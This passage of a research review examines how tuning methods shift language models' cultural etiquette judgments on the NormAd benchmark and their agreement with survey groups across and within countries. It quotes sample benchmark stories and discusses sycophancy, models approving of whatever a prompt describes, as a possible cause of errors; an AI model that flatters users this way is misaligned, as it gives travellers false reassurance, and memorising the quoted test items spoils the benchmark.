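The school questions and most of the dilemmas put to the Llama models came from the United States, but etiquette differs between countries. According to one guide to foreign customs, a guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate as a sign of abundance. In *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) turned thousands of such customs into a test and ran it on models at several stages of tuning. Preference optimisation greatly raised one large model's score, though this result depends heavily on how badly the starting model did. Another model did worse after chat tuning than after SFT alone.

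### From an etiquette guide to 2,633 stories

NormAd is the general method and NormAd-Eti ("Eti" for etiquette) is the dataset. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with people from each community and checked by community experts, religious leaders and academics. Rao and colleagues sorted the norms from its etiquette pages for 75 countries into basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gift-giving.

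GPT-4-turbo then wrote nine stories for each country and group of norms. Each story comes with a rule of thumb and a "value", a more abstract principle behind the rule. In three of the nine stories a character follows a norm (label "yes"), in three a character breaks one ("no"), and three are "neutral". For the neutral stories, the researchers used norms from a different cultural zone, so that the story would neither follow nor break the rule attached to it. They told the model not to mention nationality, place or tradition, so the characters have names like Sarah and Mark and eat at "a friend's house", whichever country the norm came from.

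GPT-4 checked whether the stories fitted their rules and rewrote those that did not, in three rounds. Later checks removed 73 stories whose rule did not match the Cultural Atlas and 20 whose value did not match the rule. That left 2,633 stories: 943 "yes", 875 "no" and 815 "neutral". A model would score 36% by always answering "yes" and 31% by always answering "neutral".

Rao and colleagues had online workers in the United States, Mexico and India check 300 of the items, with three workers per item. A majority accepted the label for 87% of the items, so roughly one label in eight is open to dispute. The Cultural Atlas describes only the dominant customs of each country, so a model can lose a point by giving an answer that a large minority there would give. GPT-4's score should be read with some caution because GPT-4 wrote and vetted the stories.

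### One story at three levels of context

In one story, Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand. The model must judge whether this was socially acceptable by choosing "yes", "no" or "neither". The correct answer is "no" because the story is based on a norm from India, where people regard the left hand as unclean. The model gets one of three kinds of context with the story.

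| Level | Context the model receives | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | "India" | Which Indian norm matters here, and whether Sarah broke it |
| Country and value | "India", with a value about traditional cleanliness and hygiene | Which specific norm lies behind the value, and whether Sarah broke it |
| Rule of thumb | "Avoid eating food with your left hand" | Whether Sarah broke the stated rule |

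Given only the country, the model has to remember the norm and notice that the hand matters. Given the value, it has fewer possible norms to consider. Given the rule of thumb, it needs no cultural knowledge, and the prompt doesn't name a country. A wrong answer with the rule of thumb means the model failed to apply a rule it was given. For example, GPT-3.5 was given the rule that a gift of flowers should have an odd number of stems, but never 13, and it judged a guest who brought 11 roses to have acted unacceptably.

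The researchers also ran the models without context. "Yes" is a sensible answer about Sarah in that case, since eating with the left hand is fine in most places. This baseline shows how much of a model's score comes from knowledge of general manners.

### How well people do

Two graduate students from India judged 480 of the stories using the rule of thumb, and their answers matched the labels 95.6% of the time. They scored 96% on "yes" stories, 92% on "no" and 98% on "neutral", and they rarely disagreed with each other. The sample is large enough to show that a careful reader finds the task easy.

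The human figure for country and value, 91.6%, is much less certain. It comes from 36 stories, 12 each for India, China and South Korea. Three students from each country judged that country's stories by majority vote. The figure corresponds to 33 correct answers out of 36, and sampling error alone would allow a range of about 78% to 97%. The students also agreed with one another much less (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45).

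These students judged their own country's customs, while the models judged those of 75 countries. A student from Seoul might do no better than GPT-4 on Peruvian customs. Rao and colleagues did not test people who were given only the country's name, the level where most models do worst, so nobody knows what a good human score would be there.

### Llama-1 after SFT, PPO, DPO and KTO

To compare tuning methods, the study used the Archangel models, which Contextual AI made from Meta's first-generation Llama models. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training. Contextual AI applied SFT to models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, then applied different preference optimisation methods to copies of each, using the same data. The data combined three public collections of rated answers, including Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and none of the collections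 is about etiquette abroad.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is the method that *KTO* introduced. Where DPO needs comparisons, KTO needs only single answers, each marked desirable or undesirable, which are cheaper to collect. It borrows from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

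$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ measures how much more probable the answer has become since SFT. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the new model and the SFT model. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to $y$. Training lowers the loss by pushing $r_\theta$ above $z_0$ for desirable answers and below it for undesirable ones. The function $\sigma$ is steepest where $r_\theta$ equals $z_0$, so an answer already far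 from that point has little further effect. For the Archangel models, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable example, so KTO learned from the same answers as DPO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the "PPO" models with an offline variant of PPO, and they call the name somewhat imprecise themselves. The variant has no reward model and learns only from existing answers, with a reward of +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. It did about as well as DPO up to 13 billion parameters and clearly worse at 30 billion, so its results on NormAd are weak evidence about the PPO used to train models such as InstructGPT.

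Rao and colleagues plot this comparison as bars without numbers, but an appendix gives each model's average recall, which is the share of stories it got right within each label, averaged over the three labels. Average recall is close to ordinary accuracy here because the labels are almost equally common. Guessing gives 0.33.

| Context | Size | SFT only | SFT + PPO (offline) | SFT + DPO | SFT + KTO |
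|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7B | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| None | 13B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| None | 30B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Country | 7B | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Country | 13B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Country | 30B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Country and value | 7B | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Country and value | 13B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
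| Country and value | 30B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Rule of thumb | 7B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Rule of thumb | 13B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rule of thumb | 30B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Rao and colleagues conclude that KTO is the most effective method for cultural adaptability. KTO has the highest score at 30 billion parameters, where it raised the result with a rule of thumb from 0.39 to 0.63. But at 7 and 13 billion, every model scored close to chance regardless of the method.

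The models after SFT alone also scored close to guessing, even when the prompt stated the rule. Some of their scores match those of a model that replies "neither" to every story, which has an average recall of 0.33, an average precision of 0.10 and an F1 score of 0.16. Precision is the share of a model's uses of a label that are right, and F1 combines precision and recall. Always answering "yes" would give a precision of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.18, and always answering "no" would give 0.11 and 0.17. The 30-billion-parameter model has exactly the "neither" scores after SFT when given the country alone or no context, and after offline PPO at every level of context. In these cases, either the model answered "neither" every time or the scoring recorded whatever it wrote as "neither".

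When the model was given only the country, KTO raised its score from 0.33 to 0.49, but the 0.33 came from a model that gave the same answer to everything. The KTO model scored 0.47 with no context at all, so naming the country added just 0.02. The model had become able to use the answer options and judge ordinary manners, but it showed almost no knowledge of how etiquette differs between countries.

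The scores for country and value point the same way. That prompt includes a hint the country-only prompt lacks, so it should be easier. Yet the KTO model fell from 0.49 to 0.35, and the DPO model went from 0.45 to the "neither" pattern. A hint about hygiene can't have made the models forget Indian table manners, so the change in the prompt must have upset the way they answered. (The caption of the corresponding chart reports that KTO and DPO improved all three sizes at this level, which the appendix does not bear out.)

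Ethayarajh and colleagues found a partly similar pattern when they had GPT-4 rate the general quality of the models' answers. Preference optimisation added almost nothing to SFT up to 7 billion parameters, and at 30 billion the offline PPO fell behind. So the NormAd result at 30 billion looks like part of a general improvement in answering questions. The rules of thumb raised the KTO model's score by 0.16 over no context, compared with 0.06 for the SFT model, but applying a stated rule is different from having new norms.

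### OLMo got worse after chat tuning

OLMo-7B is an open model, released both as an SFT version and as a chat version trained further with DPO. Unlike the small Llama-1 models, OLMo could already do the task after SFT, so comparing its two versions is a fairer test of what preference optimisation adds.

| Context | OLMo-7B after SFT | OLMo-7B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Country and value | 0.57 | 0.48 |
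| Rule of thumb | 0.75 | 0.64 |

A fall of 11 points across more than 2,600 stories is far too large to be sampling error. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference optimisation generally helps a model adapt to cultural norms. DPO raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Llama model that could barely answer beforehand, but lowered the score of an OLMo model that had been answering well.

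The OLMo chat model's decline may again have little to do with norms. With the rule of thumb, its average precision hardly changed after DPO (from 0.76 to 0.74), but its F1 score dropped from 0.74 to 0.60. This pattern arises when a model gives one of the three answers too rarely. The averages don't show which one, but "neither" is the most likely, since most of the other capable models underused it too. If so, DPO mainly made OLMo less likely to answer that a rule did not apply.

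Results from other models also suggest that a model can score well without preference optimisation. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was tuned with SFT alone, scored 0.82 when given the rule of thumb. Only GPT-4 scored higher, at 0.88, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model scored 0.71. The models come from different companies and were pre-trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tuning method.

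The study tested no base models, so its results can't show whether SFT itself changed any verdicts or how much of the knowledge came from pre-training. The SFT-only Llama models' near-chance scores don't show that they lacked this knowledge, because a model that answers "neither" to everything may still give "unacceptable" a higher probability for Sarah in India than for Sarah in Canada. To find out what the models knew before tuning, researchers could give base Llama-1 and base OLMo a few solved examples and compare their log-probabilities with and without the country in the prompt. OLMo is the better choice because the models from its later tuning stages can clearly do the task.

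### The lean towards "acceptable"

The models' accuracy depended heavily on a story's label. Rao and colleagues averaged the results of five of the best models they tested: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-70B-Chat and the 30-billion-parameter KTO model.

| Correct answer | Country | Country and value | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| No | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
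| Neutral | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Llama-2-70B-Chat, one of the five models, distorts the averages in the first column. Given only the country, it scored 0.31 overall. Much like a model that always answers "neither", it got almost every neutral story right and almost everything else wrong. The other four must have averaged about 0.94 on "yes" stories, 0.54 on "no" stories and 0.08 on neutral ones, so they leaned towards "yes" more strongly than the published averages suggest.

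Rao and colleagues attribute the pattern to agreement bias, or sycophancy, a tendency to approve of whatever the prompt describes. They interpret the poor results on neutral stories as overconfidence. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tests both explanations by running seven newer chat models on a corrected version of Rao and colleagues' 2,615-story dataset.

| Chat model | Rule of thumb | Country and value | Country | "Yes" stories, country only | "No" stories, country only | Neutral stories, country only |
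|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.928 | 0.715 | 0.653 | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.895 | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.965 | 0.623 | 0.010 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.802 | 0.627 | 0.495 | 0.940 | 0.425 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.754 | 0.550 | 0.555 | 0.780 | 0.703 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.745 | 0.619 | 0.557 | 0.938 | 0.622 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.706 | 0.622 | 0.564 | 0.927 | 0.688 | 0.000 |
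| Ministral-3B | 0.659 | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.524 | 0.626 | 0.120 |

The neutral stories make overall accuracy misleading when models are given only the country. By that measure, models seem to have improved little since GPT-4 scored 0.51. A story is "neutral" when the rule attached to it has no bearing on it. In one example, a guest called Maria greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, and the attached rule is about dressing neatly. A reader has to see that rule to tell that it is irrelevant, so "yes" is a perfectly good answer about Maria from a reader who sees only "Peru".

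Neutral stories make up 30.5% of the corrected dataset, so a model given only the country would score 69.5% if it judged every "yes" and "no" story correctly but missed all the neutral ones. With only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 94% of the "yes" and "no" stories right, a very good result for a model that had to know the norms of 75 countries. GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran without reasoning, got 80%, hardly more than the much older Mistral model's 79%.

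The original prompt does not explain what "neither" means, even when it includes the rule of thumb. When Singh and colleagues added a sentence telling models to choose "neither" if the rule does not apply, average recall on neutral stories rose from 0.47 to 0.80, but accuracy on the "yes" and "no" stories fell from 0.92 to 0.79. A vaguer sentence, which merely allowed "neither" for unclear cases, raised recall to 0.66. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from the prompt's wording.

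To separate the two things that a single answer mixes, Singh and colleagues asked about them in turn. One question was whether the rule, or the country's norms, had any bearing on the act. The other was whether the act was acceptable, with only "yes" and "no" on offer and only the stories with those labels. They scored both with Youden's J:

$$J=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1$$

Sensitivity is the share of cases of one kind that the model recognises, and specificity is the share of the other kind. A model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1. Without the rule, average J fell from 0.63 to 0.05 on whether the norm applied, but only from 0.88 to 0.53 on acceptability.

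The five smaller, open models confused whether a rule applied with whether the character had followed it. When asked only whether the rule applied, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to say it did not if the character had broken it. The two larger models, from OpenAI and Google, did not confuse the two questions when they were shown the rule. Letting Gemma write a short rationale first cut its gap from 56 points to 15. The Llama-1 models in the tuning comparison were older and had no chance to write a rationale, so the same confusion may have caused some of their errors on neutral stories.

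Even without the neutral stories, both models lean towards "acceptable". When Singh and colleagues forced a choice between "yes" and "no" and named only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna approved 40% of the violations but disapproved of just 3% of the acts that followed the norm. For Gemma the figures were 51% and 6%. When the prompt stated the rule, GPT-5.6 Luna approved only 3% of violations and Gemma 2%. This suggests that the gap doesn't come from a general habit of agreeing, which should persist when the rule is stated.

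A lack of knowledge about local customs explains this better than sycophancy does. Someone who has never heard that the left hand is unclean in India will see nothing wrong with Sarah's dinner, because most of the acts in these stories are harmless unless a custom forbids them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had evidently learned more of the customs, approved only 8% of violations when given only the country. Some models may still have a slight tendency to agree, since Mistral-7B approved 14% of violations even when given the rule, while rejecting only 1% of acceptable acts.

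Ministral-3B instead rejected 90% of the acceptable acts in the forced choice, so chat models do not all lean in the same direction. The forced choice is also affected by the preference for the word "no" that other studies found in moral dilemmas. Neither study of NormAd reversed the question by asking whether Sarah's behaviour was unacceptable, which would be the simplest way to distinguish a tendency to approve from a preference for a particular word.

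Whatever the cause, a traveller who asks a model whether something is acceptable in another country is more likely to get false reassurance than a needless warning.

### English-speaking and African-Islamic countries

Rao and colleagues also found that the stronger models they tested did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from the African-Islamic zone, while the weaker models did badly in every cultural zone. The researchers suggest that larger size and improved training help models make better use of Western cultural cues, and so widen the gap between zones.

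In the paper's charts, going from SFT alone to KTO raised the 30-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy with the rule of thumb by 0.30 in the English-speaking zone and 0.23 in the African-Islamic zone. With the country alone, the gains were 0.27 and 0.19. But the English-speaking zone has only 209 stories, against 687 for the African-Islamic zone, and the differences of 0.07 and 0.08 between the zones' gains could easily be chance.

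The starting points also differed. Given only the country, the SFT model answered "neither" to every story, so its accuracy in each zone equalled the share of neutral stories there, 28% in the English-speaking zone and 31% in the African-Islamic one. Adding the gains puts the KTO model at about 55% and 50%, a gap of five points. Part of the difference in gains therefore came from the dataset's mix of labels.

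Larger gaps appear among the Llama-2 chat models. When the prompt gave the country and value, the 70-billion-parameter model outscored the 13-billion one by 0.35 in the English-speaking zone but only 0.05 in the African-Islamic zone. This difference between zones is too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that a larger model's extra knowledge is mostly about the West. But the two models differ in size and had the same kind of tuning, so comparing them can't show that tuning created the skew.

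Western cues also cannot explain any gap that remains when the prompt gives the rule of thumb, because that prompt doesn't name a country. A likelier cause is that some rules conflict with what a model has already learned about manners. A rule like "greet everyone before you sit down" probably fits what it has learned, whereas a rule to leave food on the plate may not. Comparing scores across zones with no context would test this. If models already did better on stories from the English-speaking zone, the general manners they had learned would explain part of the gap.

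In the newer results, the difference is smaller and the ranking is less Western. The results are accuracies averaged over Singh and colleagues' seven models, with the three labels weighted equally.

| Cultural zone | Country | Country and value |
|---|---|---|
| Confucian | 0.580 | 0.630 |
| Protestant Europe | 0.560 | 0.589 |
| English-speaking | 0.551 | 0.628 |
| Catholic Europe | 0.539 | 0.606 |
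| West and South Asia | 0.526 | 0.606 |
| Orthodox Europe | 0.504 | 0.572 |
| African-Islamic | 0.504 | 0.578 |
| Latin America | 0.492 | 0.557 |

The English-speaking zone is still about five points ahead of the African-Islamic zone, although their margins of error overlap when models are given only the country. The Confucian zone comes first, and Orthodox Europe is level with the African-Islamic zone. Singh and colleagues treat the ranking as descriptive and consider even the gap between the Confucian zone and Latin America marginal. Five of the seven models are small, so the average may hide a different pattern in the best ones.

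A single topic can change a zone's score. Gift-giving is the hardest of the four groups of norms at every level of context, because its rules often depend on numbers, colours and wrapping. In 22 of the Latin American stories, someone breaks a rule about gifts. Given only the country, Gemma approved all 22, GPT-5.6 Luna approved 19 and Gemini 3.8 Flash approved one.

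## Whose opinions tuning moves a model towards: survey comparisons within and between countries

Unlike the stories in NormAd, questions about abortion, guns or alcohol have no label that counts as correct, because people within a single country disagree about them. Researchers therefore compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of answers in a survey, and look for the groups whose answers are most similar. In the best-known comparisons, the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberal and educated Americans than to those of other Americans, and the answers of open chat models were closer to those of Americans than to those of Jordanians or Nigerians. Tuned models also tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, which can change these similarity scores even when the model still favours the same answer.

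### Scoring a model against sixty groups

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. They compared four base models and five tuned models, all from OpenAI or AI21 Labs, with the US public and with 60 groups within it, defined by traits such as income, age, religion and party.

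For each question, they took the probability that the model gave to each option's letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They then scored the match with a group:

$$\mathcal{R}_m^G=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathcal{WD}\big(D_m(q),D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $D_m(q)$ is the model's distribution of answers to question $q$, $D_G(q)$ is the group's, $Q$ is the set of questions and $N$ is the number of options. $\mathcal{WD}$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the probability by one option counts as 1. "Always" is therefore closer to "sometimes" than to "never". The result, called the representativeness score, is 1 for a perfect match.

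Suppose a survey asks how acceptable it is to visit a friend without calling first, and half the public is strict about this while the other half is relaxed. The percentages are invented.

| | Always | Sometimes | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict half | 5 | 15 | 20 | 60 |
| Relaxed half | 25 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Whole public | 15 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Base model | 20 | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Tuned model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

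With ordered options, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The running totals after each of the first three options are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.65 for the base model and 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55 for the public. The gaps add up to 0.20, so the score is $1-0.20/3=0.93$. For the tuned model the gaps add up to 1.05, and the score is 0.65. "Never" is the most common answer in every row, but the tuned model's agreement with the public is 0.28 lower than the base model's.

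Tuning also reverses which group the model agrees with more. The base model scores 0.80 with the strict half and 0.93 with the relaxed half, while the tuned model scores 0.78 and 0.52. Agreement with the strict half fell slightly, but agreement with the relaxed half fell much more.

### Liberals and graduates lost the least

OpenAI's models changed in a similar way. The first four columns below show the base model davinci and three tuned models, and the last two show AI21's j1-grande and its tuned version.

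| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | j1-grande | j1-grande-v2-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
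| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.789 |

Between davinci and text-davinci-003, agreement fell with every group. It fell by 0.053 for liberals and 0.111 for the very conservative, and by twice as much for people who didn't finish high school as for postgraduates. Agreement with people over 65 was low in the base models too, and tuning did not widen the gap with younger people. It fell by 0.072 for people over 65 and 0.095 for people under 30.

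Santurkar and colleagues note that the favoured groups resemble the workers OpenAI described in its InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. They caution that OpenAI may have used other workers for the models it sold. AI21's tuning barely changed the pattern, so tuning doesn't automatically move a model towards liberals' opinions.

It is harder to say which stage caused the drift. Text-davinci-001 had only SFT and had already lost more agreement with conservatives than with liberals. Text-davinci-002 also had only SFT, but OpenAI built it from a different starting model, so comparing it with davinci does not isolate the effect of tuning. Text-davinci-003, an improved version of text-davinci-002, lost agreement with every group again.

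The base models' high scores may also overstate how well they capture public opinion. Ada has the best score with most groups, though it is the smallest of the nine models, with 350 million parameters against davinci's 175 billion. This is probably because ada spreads its probability evenly, which this measure rewards on divisive questions, rather than because it has learned more about American opinion. In the invented example, a model that gave every option 25% would score 0.85 with the public, well above the tuned model. It would score 0.98 with the relaxed half, whose answers are spread out, and only 0.72 with the strict half. Base models may appear closer to poorer and less educated Americans partly because these groups' answers are more evenly spread.

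### The answers become narrower

Text-davinci-003 typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to one option. When asked about Joe Biden, it expressed approval more than 99% of the time, a level that no real group of Democrats would reach. Santurkar and colleagues adjusted each group's survey answers so that almost all the weight lay on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the adjusted answers of liberals and moderates, so it reproduced the typical liberal answer but not the disagreement among liberals.

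Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found the same narrowing in a newer model and traced it across training stages. The models read short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted how each person had answered. The study started with the base model Llama 3.1 70B and followed it through the stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented chat model built on it.

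| Stage | Exact answers | Spread compared with people | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the model's predictions divided by that of the real answers. After SFT the model predicted individuals slightly better, but its predictions as a whole matched the population worse because they varied too little. DPO restored only a little of the variety. This is direct evidence that narrower answers can lower agreement with a population. However, it comes from six questions, two of them from the survey's block on what is justifiable, and the base model's answers varied more than people's do. Ziaei also fine-tuned models on the survey's own answers, which raised accuracy but narrowed the spread further.

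A tuned model may still be able to estimate how divided people are. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave three pairs of base and tuned models 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. In one task, the models answered in their own words as survey participants, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In the other, the models estimated the percentage of people who had chosen each option. The figures are average Wasserstein distances from the real answers, so lower is better. Giving every option equal weight would score 0.582.

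| Model | Answering as participants | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.703 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.573 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.643 | 0.347 |

When the models answered as survey participants, the base models did clearly better than a baseline that gives every answer equal weight, so their advantage doesn't come only from spreading their answers evenly. Two of the three tuned models did worse than this baseline. But when the models estimated the percentage of people giving each answer, the tuned models did better than their base models in two pairs and equally well in the third. Tuning had damaged the variety of the models' own answers more than their knowledge of other people's answers. When the models answered for particular groups, such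 as Republicans or Protestants, the tuned models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models showed about 70% of the real differences.

### Americans, Jordanians and Nigerians

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, extended the comparison to other countries. They followed two 7-billion-parameter base models through four tuning processes, and in most cases included the intermediate SFT version.

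| Base model | After SFT | Chat model | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Not released | Llama 2 Chat | PPO, human feedback |
| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | DPO, feedback from GPT-4 |
| Mistral | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling LM | PPO, feedback from GPT-4 |
| Mistral | Mistral SFT | Zephyr | DPO, feedback from GPT-4 |

Ryan and colleagues used the 245 questions from GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection of international survey questions, that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. They measured a model's agreement with a country as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answer distributions. This divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and, unlike the Wasserstein distance, ignores the order of the options. They then compared agreement with the United States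 to agreement with each of the other six countries.

| Lead of the United States over | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other chat models moved in similar ways. Every model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before tuning, and less afterwards. The gaps in agreement between Americans and either Germans or Australians did not change significantly, and the gap between Americans and Brazilians hardly changed. These results are differences between countries, so they don't show whether agreement with Americans rose. Agreement might have fallen for every country, as in OpinionQA, but by less for some than for others.

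One of the questions asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. "Not a moral issue" was the most common answer in the United States (47%) and Australia (46%), and 40% of Germans chose it. In Jordan, 86% called drinking unacceptable, as did 69% in Nigeria. A model that shifts towards "not a moral issue" moves closer to Americans, Australians and Germans. The result is therefore better described as a move towards a set of countries with similar views than towards the United States in particular.

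The developer's nationality does not explain the shift. Ryan and colleagues repeated the test with two Chinese model families, Qwen and Yi. Relative to agreement with US opinion, Qwen's agreement with opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria stayed about the same or fell, and Yi's fell. Yi's developers had used only SFT, on data that included a collection almost entirely in Chinese. So SFT alone can produce the shift, and training on Chinese text does not necessarily bring a model closer to Chinese opinion.

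The researchers could trace some effects on language skills to the SFT data. About 13% of Tülu's supposedly English data was in other languages, and the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English, and the model got significantly worse at finding answers in a passage in six of the nine. Gains also differed between English dialects. When models had to name the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game, SFT on Mistral raised accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Preference optimisation changed accuracy much less.

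No such explanation exists for the shift in opinions. The study used models that others had released, so it could not change one part of the training while holding the rest fixed. *Value Drifts*, which measures a model's stances repeatedly during training, comes closer to doing that.

### What reward models prefer

Preference optimisation can favour a group's opinions only if the reward model, or the people and models comparing answers, already favour them. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind Starling LM with 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best coffee. They filled in the answer with each of 181 countries and compared the rewards. The United States ranked second, after Morocco. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, the ranking correlated at 0.926 with Americans' ratings of them.

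Starling LM did not adopt these preferences. Its ranking of countries stayed close to those of the other Mistral models, including the base model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that the training prompts don't cover, so the views from pre-training remain on those subjects.

Evidence from more political subjects is different. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described conflicts between two countries to seven pairs of base and chat models and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Tuning made all three Western models less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, but none of the other Chinese chat models ended up clearly favouring China. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction that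 matched where they were developed, which could be chance, though Qwen's change is too large to dismiss. The base models might also have had preferences that the multiple-choice format failed to reveal. The two studies may disagree because developers are more likely to cover military disputes than coffee in their tuning data.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on questions from OpinionQA. It converted the rewards for each question's options into shares that add up to one and compared these with the answers of the 60 groups. The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South, people with less education and people on low incomes. Adding a description of a group to the prompt hardly improved a reward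 model's match with that group.

These groups are nearly the opposite of those that OpenAI's tuned models favoured, and they are the kinds of people the base models matched best. If the rewards for different options were close together, the shares would be nearly even, and groups with evenly spread opinions would again look like the best match. The results therefore don't show that reward models have learned the outlook of poorer Southerners.

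A reward model that resembles a divided public can still train a language model that strongly favours one answer. Under Elle's method, two answers whose rewards differ by 0.2 get shares of 55% and 45%. In preference optimisation with $\beta=0.1$, the same difference multiplies the odds by about 7.4, as in the earlier example, so a model that starts with equal probabilities for the two answers ends up at 88% and 12%. Elle did not train any models on these rewards, so it is unknown how much this happens in practice.

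### BLOOM and BLOOMZ

Survey questions about what is justifiable are closer to norms than most opinion poll questions. *Exploring Cultural Variations*, by Mohammadi and colleagues, used them to compare about 20 models with the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew survey on moral issues. It included BLOOM, a multilingual base model, and BLOOMZ, its instruction-tuned counterpart, to test how instruction tuning affects moral responses. The paper's conclusions are uncertain because it mixed scoring methods.

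| Model | Parameters | Correlation with World Values Survey | Correlation with Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | −0.048 | None reported |
| BLOOMZ | 560 million | None reported | 0.443 |

The two models differ in size and were tested on different surveys, so comparing them cannot show whether instruction tuning helped. A related study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), lists 560-million-parameter versions of both models, which would have allowed a fair comparison, but it reports only one row of results, labelled "BLOOM".

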